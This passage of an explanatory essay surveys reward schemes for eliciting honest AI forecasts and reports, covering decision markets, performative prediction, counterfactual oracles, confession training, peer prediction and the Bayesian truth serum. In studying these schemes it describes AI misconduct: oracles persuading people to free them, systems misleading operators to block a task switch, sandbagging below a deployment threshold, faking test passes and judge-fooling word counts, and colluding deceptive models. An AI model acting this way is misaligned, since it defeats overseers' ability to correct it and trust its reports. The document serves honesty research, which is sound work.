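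Hudson objects that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, even with a very small probability, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. In training an AI system, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of data, because the trainer rarely sees the unlikely options tried.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's result. The manager might show both products to a test panel, score the adviser on his forecasts of the panel's reactions, and then always launch the more promising product. His score then doesn't depend on her decision. But it rewards him for predicting the panel's reactions, which helps her only as far as the panel resembles the market.

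### Paying a share of the result

The manager could give the adviser a share in the launch instead of paying for accuracy. If a share pays 1 when the product succeeds, the adviser expects 0.6 from A and 0.1 from B, so he recommends A. The rule is no longer symmetric, because it pays more for success than for failure.

A free share gives him no reason to state the chance of success correctly, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that selling shares at rising prices does. Suppose he can buy any fraction of one share, and the price rises evenly from 0 for the first sliver to 1 for the last. He keeps buying until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth, so the amount he buys reveals his estimate. If she launches A, he buys 0.6 of a share at an average price of 0.3 and expects a profit of 0.18. With B, he would buy 0.1 of a share and expect a profit of 0.005. He therefore wants her to choose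 A and has a reason to state its chance of success correctly.

The repaired reward from the last section is also a share in being right. For an honest model, its expected value is p², which would be 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, twice the adviser's profit in each case.

Paying the adviser in shares can't reward him for revealing everything the manager might want to know. Suppose one product is sure to earn 50 and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 100. Their shares are worth the same on average, so the adviser has no reason to say which is the gamble. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this limit applies to every proper rule for such decisions. Beyond the recommendation itself, a rule can strictly reward him only for revealing the expected gain. Rewarding him for any other detail about the result would tempt him to recommend actions whose details are easy to predict.

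The manager also has to put a number on what she gets. That is easy for sales, but Hudson points out that specifying what people value is a notoriously hard part of AI alignment. She could avoid writing down her values in advance by asking for a full forecast of each option's results and rating the actual result afterwards. But Hudson also worries that the result may change what she wants or her ability to report it honestly, and rating it afterwards doesn't solve that problem. An adviser rewarded according to how satisfied she says she is benefits from anything that makes her report more satisfaction.

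Oesterheld and Conitzer add that if she consults several experts, none of them should be able to bet against the project. An expert who profits when the project goes badly has a reason to steer her towards a bad choice.

### Offsetting the adviser's stake

So far the adviser has cared only about his pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an adviser who also cares which decision his forecast leads to. In the paper's example, a mayor asks for a weekend weather forecast before booking either the park or a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

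Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40 per cent, and that booking is worth 0.2 to the forecaster. She pays him 1 minus his squared error. If he believes the chance is 30 per cent and reports that, his expected pay is 0.79 and she books the park. If he reports just over 40 per cent, his expected pay falls to 0.78, but the hall booking gives him another 0.2.

Boutilier's solution is for the mayor to subtract the forecaster's stake in whichever decision she takes:

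pay = proper score − stake in the decision taken.

If she books the hall, she deducts 0.2, which cancels what he gains from the booking. His pay and stake then total 0.79 for the honest forecast and 0.78 for the misreport. Boutilier proves that every proper way of paying such an expert has this form. The forecaster doesn't have to know about the 40 per cent threshold, because she can promise him that she will deduct his stake in whatever she books.

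Equal-markup pricing is the special case in which the score is constant. A repair costs the mechanic money, so his stake in it is negative, and subtracting that stake means adding his cost. Each price is then the cost plus the same fixed amount. One of Boutilier's rules works in much the same way, paying the forecaster the difference between what he would have got from his favourite decision and what he gets from the actual one. The rule pays him 0.2 if the mayor books the park and nothing if she books the hall. His total is 0.2 either way, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper, and his honesty again depends on how he breaks a tie.

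The deduction may leave the forecaster owing money, and he might then refuse to answer. To be sure that he answers, whatever he expects the mayor to decide without him, she must leave him at least as well off as his favourite decision would. The rule just described is the cheapest proper rule that does this. Boutilier therefore advises consulting experts whose interests match the decision maker's, whose stakes are small by comparison, or whose job requires them to answer.

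The mayor must also know the forecaster's stake in the booking. If it is really worth 0.21 to him and she deducts 0.20, he still gains 0.01 when she books the hall. Moving his forecast by *d* lowers his expected score by d², so he will move it by up to 0.1 and report just over 40 per cent whenever he believes the chance is between 30 and 40. A small error about the stake can therefore cause a fairly large misreport, but only near the threshold, where the mayor cares least which venue she books. A forecaster who believes 10 per cent still reports 10. If the score were constant, he would report over 40 per cent whatever he believed, because doing so would gain him 0.01 and lose him nothing. Boutilier derives general limits on such misreports and suggests making the score steeper around the thresholds that matter.

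None of this solves the problem with the product launch. Everybody can see whether it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place, and the forecaster's stake comes from outside the score, whereas the adviser's extra 0.15 for product B comes from the score itself. The manager could cancel that extra by adding 0.15 to the adviser's pay whenever she launches A, but to calculate that amount she would need to know both products' chances of success, which she is asking him to tell her.

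### Forecasts that change the event

A *performative prediction* changes the chance of the event it predicts. Forecasts of inflation affect what people buy, and forecasts of crime affect where the police go. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. After a published forecast of *p*, the chance of a run is

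f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is honest in this setting if it is a *fixed point*, meaning it matches the chance of the event once people have read it. This bank has three, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Applying the squared-error penalty to their formula shows which forecasts an accuracy reward would favour.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected penalty |
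|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The system gets the highest reward for forecasting that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the run so likely that little uncertainty remains to be penalised. A forecast of 10 per cent would have been honest and left the bank fairly safe, but the system would have received a larger penalty.

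An honest forecast usually scores worse than a slightly dishonest one. After a forecast of *p*, the expected penalty is f(1 − f) + (p − f)², where *f* is the resulting chance. At a fixed point, where *p* equals *f*, the second term is zero, and because it is a square, a tiny misreport hardly raises it. The first term falls in proportion to how far the misreport pushes the event towards certainty. A small misreport in that direction therefore lowers the expected penalty, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the chance is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness in some cases, including cases with only one honest forecast. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

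A simulation tested how large the errors might be, using random worlds with five possible outcomes in which the forecast influenced the result. In the 948 solved cases, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of them it was above 0.14. These are toy worlds with simple forms of influence, so the figures show that substantial errors are possible but give little evidence of how common they would be in practice.

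A better scoring rule helps only with yes-or-no events. If the forecast's influence on such an event has a known limit, some rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. When there are several fixed points, these rules also still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a level that grows with the forecast's influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events. In the paper's model, which includes audits, a simple class of other rules discourages manipulation.

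### Training that ignores the influence

Oesterheld and colleagues get better results by changing how the system learns. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes what happens, and then moves the forecast towards the observed frequency as if the forecast had not affected it. If the newspaper first forecasts a 30 per cent chance of a run, the actual chance is 24.6 per cent. That becomes the next forecast, the chance falls further, and the forecasts settle at 10 per cent. If the first forecast is 70 per cent, they climb to 90 per cent.

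The forecasts at both end points are honest, and the system doesn't choose between them to raise its score. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer. The bank that started at 70 per cent still suffers a run, but the training doesn't select for forecasts that cause runs.

Training on historical records also doesn't reward influence, because a new forecast can't change the past. Hudson lists several ways the problem could still appear. A system might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the systems whose forecasts come true most often. A system that learned to be accurate on historical data might keep pursuing accuracy once it can influence events. If a trainer lets people act on an answer and then rewards the system for having been right, the reward directly reinforces self-fulfilling answers.

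### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) is much more pessimistic about what an answer could cause. It considers an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping human control would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one answer would persuade or trick people into letting it out. An oracle that maximises its reward will then give such an answer.

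The *counterfactual oracle* writes its answer, and a chance event then determines what follows. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that. Occasionally there is an *erasure*, in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system instead waits for the actual outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

This design combines a flat reward with a strict one. If people read the answer, the oracle earns zero whatever it said, so it gains nothing by influencing them. The strict reward applies only when nobody has read the answer, so the answer can't have influenced anyone. The oracle's best answer is therefore its honest forecast of what will happen if nobody sees the forecast.

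That may differ from what happens when people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company earned between 0 and 25, depending on its place in the list. If people read it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody read, but not on the published ones. A self-consistent forecast for that company, one that comes true once published, would have been 10.5, but this reward never encourages it.

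For warnings, the counterfactual answer is often more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks an oracle about future dangers wants predictions that turn out false because people act on them. It also describes a variant where the erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw real answers away.

The original design works only if the automatic scorer can't be manipulated, the question is precise enough for it to score, and the relevant facts come to light even though nobody has read the answer. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, they must actually try the treatment after an erasure. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The oracle also learns slowly.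 If one answer in a hundred is erased, it gets feedback on one question in a hundred.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. This limits how it can affect its readers, but since people read every answer, it can still earn more reward by choosing a self-fulfilling one. If it names the share that will rise most, for example, investors may buy that share because of the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

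### Compensating rewards

Armstrong's *indifference methods* apply when a system could gain reward by causing or preventing an event. They leave the event's effects in place and add a reward that cancels the gain. For example, a system might expect a reward of 10 if it finishes its present task and 4 if its operators switch it to another one. It would gain 6 by preventing the switch, perhaps by misleading the operators about its progress. If the trainer adds 6 whenever the switch happens, the system expects 10 in either case and gains nothing by misleading them.

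The compensation is the same difference that Boutilier's scheme pays the forecaster, and it requires the same knowledge. If the trainer adds only 5, the system still gains 1 by preventing the switch, and if she adds 7, it gains 1 by causing the switch. She could calculate the compensation from the system's own estimates of its future rewards, but only if those estimates are right and the system can't inflate them.

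Exact compensation also gives the system no reason to protect the switch. If the switch breaks and repairing it would lower the system's reward by 0.1, the system has a reason to leave it broken, much as the mechanic with equal markups skips an inspection that takes up his time.

### Two forecasters against each other

Hudson removes the adviser's interest in the decision without anyone needing to know how large that interest is. The manager asks two advisers to forecast both products and pays each his own score minus the other's. If she launches product B, which is easy to predict, both advisers score better and the difference stays the same. Subtracting the rival's score serves the same purpose as Boutilier's deduction, because that score reflects how hard the launched product was to predict.

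Suppose both advisers know that the true chances are 60 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B, and the manager uses the higher of the two forecasts for each product. The table shows each adviser's expected reward if they both give the same forecasts, and what one of them gains by switching to the true chances.

| What both advisers say | Product launched | Each adviser's score | Gain from switching to the truth |
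|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | A | 0 | – |
| A has a 5% chance | B | 0 | 0.30 |
| B has a 70% chance | B | 0 | 0.36 |

In the second row, an adviser who switches to 60 per cent gets A launched and beats his rival by the square of 0.55. In the third, the manager still launches B because of the rival's forecast, and the honest adviser beats the rival by the square of 0.6. Hudson proves more generally that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves this, so Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident and developers would have to build them in.

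The advisers have no strict incentive to be accurate about actions she doesn't take, but they can't exaggerate so much that a rival could profit by getting one of those actions chosen. If she wants honest forecasts for more actions, she can choose at random among only those she finds acceptable, so she never risks a catastrophic one. The method also cancels only the interest in her decision that comes from the score, so an adviser whose cousin owns the banquet hall would still want her to choose it.

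Hudson also offers joint scoring as a remedy for performative predictions. A forecast influences events through what people do in response, so the person asking can request a separate forecast for each response. The bank's regulator, for instance, could ask how likely a run is if she guarantees deposits and how likely it is if she does nothing, and then choose. The responses have to be specific enough for this to work. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant he would enjoy but not which dish. A forecast that he won't enjoy his lunch may come true because it leads him to order something cheap.

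Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He designed the training so that models could gain accuracy by influencing a simulated decision maker. Models trained without joint scoring became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept rising. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than taking away the reward for influence.

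The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same things, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. When one forecaster knows more than another, he can gain by lying. Suppose one adviser knows the true chances, while his rival sincerely believes that A has a 45 per cent chance and B 50. If the informed adviser is honest, the manager launches A, and he beats his rival by the square of 0.15, or about 0.02. If he says 45 per cent for A, she launches B because of the rival's mistake, and he wins by the square of 0.4, or 0.16. In Hudson's experiments, both forecasts came from the same model with different parts of it randomly switched off. The resulting small differences caused no dishonesty, but the experiments barely test what happens when one forecaster knows much more than the other.

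## What can be rewarded when nobody can check the answer?

Scoring rules work only if somebody finds out the truth at least occasionally, but the hurried grader may never learn what is in her contract. As in the garage, a reward based on the report alone can't make honesty strictly better for the system, so she also needs to base it on something that varies with what the system found. One possibility is the system's own account of how it did the work, which may be easier to check than the work itself. Another is a second system's report on the same contract.

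### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that Joglekar and colleagues set out in full in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The model writes its answer and then a second output, called a *confession*.

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way, for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and so on.
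2. A further message asks the model for a report. The report lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or judgement calls.
3. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy.
4. The training algorithm applies that score only to the report. The answer's score stays the same whatever the report admits.

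Suppose a model earns one point for code that passes some tests, and it used a trick to pass them. If a single grader reads everything and withholds the point from any model that admits to a trick, the model loses the point by admitting it. If the answer and the admission are rewarded separately, the model keeps the point for its answer and can also earn a reward for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line where wrongdoers can collect the reward for turning themselves in and also keep the proceeds.

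The arrangement resembles separating the prescribing of drugs from their dispensing, since the model's report no longer affects its reward for the work. On its own, this would make the reward for the report flat, so the model would be only as honest as its reference model. The incentive to be more honest has to come from scoring the report itself.

Step 4 also matters in the other direction. If the trainer added the two scores together and reinforced everything with the sum, a model might do best by cheating blatantly and then describing what it did, because blatant cheating is easy to confess convincingly.

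OpenAI says its practice is to hide a model's reasoning text from automated graders as well, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders saw it in some training runs for recent models.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, using relatively little data and computation. It then tested the model on unfamiliar tasks designed to get it to cheat, hallucinate, scheme or ignore instructions. Averaged over these tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases.

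The share of its faults that the model hid depends on how often it misbehaved, and is not the same as that figure. The model hid 9 per cent of its faults if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it misbehaved in a tenth of cases.

OpenAI's post gives no matching average for false admissions. Some models do make them without any confession training. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four traits, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, that nobody had trained into it. It claimed to have them in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models. (Some of these confessions may be true, since an ordinary model can invent citations without special training.)

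Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because even before the run it either said so or didn't raise the matter. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it wasn't sure.

The results got worse on one test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). The model had read that nobody would deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an overseer would most want to know the reason the model left out.

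### A judge that makes mistakes

The judge also has no answer key showing whether the answer really complied. OpenAI rewards the model for a structured account backed by evidence. The method assumes that a true account is easier to write than an invented one that convinces the judge.

Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a coding problem that the model has a 10 per cent chance of solving and a 50 per cent chance of faking successfully, so faking earns more reward on average. The confession judge may also accept a false denial half the time. But the model can show exactly how it faked the solution. If the judge accepts that explanation more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying it.

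OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge accepted these false counts more often as training went on. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. Once a confession identifies a sentence as the wrong length, even a poor judge can confirm it.

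The same thing could help with the contract, because if the system admits that it skipped a clause on page 212, the grader can check that page. If the system says "I left nothing out", she has no particular page to check, whether or not the claim is true. If she accepts 95 per cent of such assurances and 98 per cent of documented admissions, a system that has skipped a clause gains only 0.03 by admitting it.

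Barak and colleagues' condition also covers only the cases where the model did something wrong. When it did nothing wrong, it has to earn more by saying so than by inventing a fault. Suppose the judge is biased towards admissions and accepts 90 per cent of them, true or invented, but only 80 per cent of true claims to have complied. The model would then do best to confess every time. The judge's errors again act as a markup, here on admissions.

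### What a confession leaves out

According to OpenAI, almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A system that overlooked page 212 will sincerely report that its summary is complete. Barak and colleagues note that a model may also answer every question on the form honestly and still not mention a fault that none of the questions covered. The reasoning text can reveal such faults. In many of their comparisons, a monitor caught more by reading it than by reading the confession, though some of those tests were poorly suited to confessions.

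It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. A model that had started checking its work properly might also move from "I'm not sure whether I broke the rule" to "I broke the rule". Telling the two apart would require starting with a model that lies in its confessions before training.

Such a model would need to have something to lose by confessing. An admission doesn't reduce the model's reward in this scheme, but OpenAI wants to use confessions to find and diagnose faults, so developers may stop whatever the model admits to. If they did, a model with a hidden aim would lose its chance to pursue it.

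Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models on examples of making a factual error and then admitting it. When questioned afterwards, these models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when the prompt pressed them to keep those objectives secret. Because the method imitates examples and uses no reward, the result supports the idea that owning up can become a general habit more than it supports OpenAI's particular incentive.

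Even with separate rewards, confession training changes the same parameters that produce the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory make the answers worse. Its own method puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters and switches them off while the model answers. Barak and colleagues see the shared parameters as an advantage, because when the model confesses it can draw on everything it computed while answering, including what it never put into words. *Split Personality Training* also mentions work at Anthropic in which training for honesty in ordinary conversation improved self-reports, so a special channel may not be essential.

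### Paying by comparison with another report

A confession still needs a judge who can confirm it, but *peer prediction* does not, because it rewards a report by comparing it with another agent's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises it, each agent gets a higher reward the better its report predicts a randomly chosen peer's report, and honesty is then strictly best if the peer is honest too.

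Suppose two AI systems read the same contract, which is equally likely to be fine or flawed. Each reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They reach the same finding when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A system that finds a flaw should therefore put the chance that the other finds one at 68 per cent, and a system that finds none should put it at 32 per cent.

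The trainer treats the report "flawed" as a forecast of 68 per cent that the other system will also report "flawed", and "fine" as a forecast of 32 per cent. She sets the reward to 1 minus the forecast's squared error, which gives 0.90 if the two reports agree and 0.54 if they don't. If the other system is honest, the average reward is 0.78 for an honest report and 0.65 for a misreport.

The system's expected reward for reporting "flawed" depends on what it found, unlike the mechanic's pay, because its finding changes what it expects the other system to report. If the other system chose its report by tossing a coin, the first would gain nothing by being honest. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a scheme for honest grading that failed for this reason, since the number used to score each grader was, by construction, unrelated to what that grader had seen.

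### Agreeing on nothing

The table shows the average pay of the second system under the same rule.

| First system | Second system | How often they agree | Second system's average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% | 0.78 |
| Honest | Always "fine" | 50% | 0.72 |
| Honest | Opposite of what it found | 32% | 0.65 |
| Opposite of what it found | Opposite of what it found | 68% | 0.78 |
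| Always "fine" | Always "fine" | 100% | 0.90 |

The bottom row is the worst outcome for the trainer and the best for both systems. It is also an equilibrium, because a system that reported a flaw while the other always said "fine" would get only 0.54. Neither system needs to read the contract, so if reading takes any effort, they have even more reason to prefer this outcome.

A trainer can remove the advantage by rewarding only agreement beyond what would occur anyway, for example by subtracting the rate at which the systems' reports on *different* contracts agree. Honest systems then keep 68 − 50 = 18 percentage points of agreement, and systems that always say "fine" keep 100 − 100 = 0. But systems that invert every answer also keep 18, because comparing the reports can't show which word means what.

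Rewarding agreement alone fails for another reason when flaws are rare. Suppose only one contract in ten has a flaw and everything else stays the same. A system that finds a flaw should expect the other to find one only 38 per cent of the time, since its own finding is quite likely a false alarm, so it is more likely to agree with the other system by saying "fine". Scoring the implied forecasts still works. The honest report is scored as a forecast of 38 per cent and the misreport as one of 22 per cent, which gives expected rewards of 0.763 for honesty and 0.735 for the misreport. But the trainer needs these percentages to set the rewards, and it's hard to see where she would get them for questions that nobody can check.

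### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) gets the percentages from the respondents. Each gives an answer and also predicts how the whole group will answer. The answer then earns

log(share of the group that gave it / share that the group predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everybody's predictions. Each respondent also pays a penalty for an inaccurate prediction, namely the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the predicted ones.

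Suppose ten respondents answer a question. Four say "true", six say "false", and all ten predicted that 25 per cent would say "true". Those who said "true" score log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who said "false" score log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everybody also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than predicted.

The figures for rare flaws show why this favours honesty. A reviewer who found a flaw expects 38 per cent of the others to find one, while a reviewer who found none expects 22 per cent. Anyone who found a flaw should therefore expect the group to underestimate how many did, so "flawed" is likely to be surprisingly common. If the group is large enough and the others are honest, honesty is then a best choice for each respondent.

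### Training a model against its own answers

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum as a training reward to stop models from giving in to a user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's view, without labels showing which answers were right. For each question, 64 answers from the model served as the respondents.

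Before training, the user's view changed the model's answer to 23 per cent of the test questions. After training, it changed 4 per cent, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Training the same model on the right answers reduced the share of changed answers to 5 per cent, with an accuracy of 97 per cent. Two simpler methods that use the right answers did at least as well on this measure with about one eightieth of the computation.

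The method worked less well on other models. On three of the four the researchers tried, the share of changed answers rose by up to 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. On the fourth, Phi-3, it fell by 9 points, but the researchers had to pick that version by hand using the answer key, because further training made the model give one answer to everything. SmolLM3 also gave one answer to everything when they trained it without the penalty for bad predictions, and its accuracy fell to around 50 per cent.

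In theory, if everyone gives the same answer and predicts it with certainty, the truth serum's rewards are all zero and training stops. Mytsyk and colleagues explain that a model can still be rewarded for moving toward unanimity. While the answers are converging and the predictions lag behind, the popular answer is more common than predicted and earns a bonus. Once the model reaches unanimity, all its answers earn the same reward, so nothing moves it away.

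The truth serum's guarantee of honesty may not have produced the good result either. Mytsyk and colleagues tried a variant with a stronger guarantee, which holds even for small groups, and it made the model give in more often. A variant with a weaker guarantee, which doesn't ask for predictions at all, worked about as well as the original. They suspect the improvement comes from the extra reward for rarer answers. If so, the reward includes a markup for disagreeing with the crowd, which happens to help when the crowd is repeating the user's view.

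### Scoring by a much weaker model

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps predict another model's answer. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the probability from 10 to 20 per cent, it earns log 2, or 0.69. If everyone always gives the same known answer, reading one doesn't change the expert's estimate of another, so the participants earn nothing for agreeing.

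They first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, with no answer key, to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

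Direct judges did worse than chance at telling honest models from deceptive ones when the models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than those of a capable expert, which can largely work out the answer without help.

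The scores roughly indicate whether an answer is right, but their reliability varies by subject. Across groups of questions, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.82 for biology, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. This is discouraging because the scores track accuracy well in mathematics, where a trainer is most likely to have an answer key already.

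The method can also fail when several participants are deceptive. In tests with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored below the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. The method held up better with a smaller expert. It also worked in other tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, so it doesn't simply reward the majority. But Qiu and colleagues prove only that a participant can't gain by being the only one to deceive, and they leave collusion to future research.

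### When the models share a mistake

Models can be wrong together without colluding. Suppose 90 per cent of systems miss a trap in a contract, and one system sees it. In the two-system example with payments of 0.90 and 0.54, that system's expected payment is 0.57 for reporting the trap and 0.86 for saying "fine". Honesty lowers its expected payment because it knows more than its peer, and graders most need help with systems that know more than others.

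The truth serum can reward such a system if some other reviewers also see the trap. Suppose ten reviewers in a hundred see it, answer "flawed" and predict that 10 per cent will give that answer, while the other ninety answer "fine" and predict that 2 per cent will answer "flawed". "Flawed" is then about four times as common as predicted and earns 1.45, while "fine" earns −0.08. This works because those who see the trap also know how many will miss it. If nobody sees the trap, comparing reports can't reveal it. In the experiment by Mytsyk and colleagues, all 64 respondents were copies of one model, so the reward could at best bring out what that model already believed.

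Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

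Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models didn't consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 items of code review. Every version of the truth serum's correction for surprise was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, though its stated confidence was better calibrated. The paper notes that the models largely share their training data. Shared errors are also a concern for *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which rewards a panel of models for agreeing with one another and then steers another model towards the majority's verdict, so that model learns any misconception the panel shares.

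On some kinds of question, agreement between different models is evidence that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models choose among 12 candidate answers to reasoning problems. On one set of problems, the consensus was right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for taking the most common candidate and 30.0 per cent for asking a single model to judge. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors. A slip in a long calculation can lead to many different wrong numbers, so two models that reach the same number are probably right, but a popular misconception leads them all to the same wrong answer. A trainer can measure how often models make the same errors only if she knows the answers, so she has to guess whether the rate is the same on other questions.
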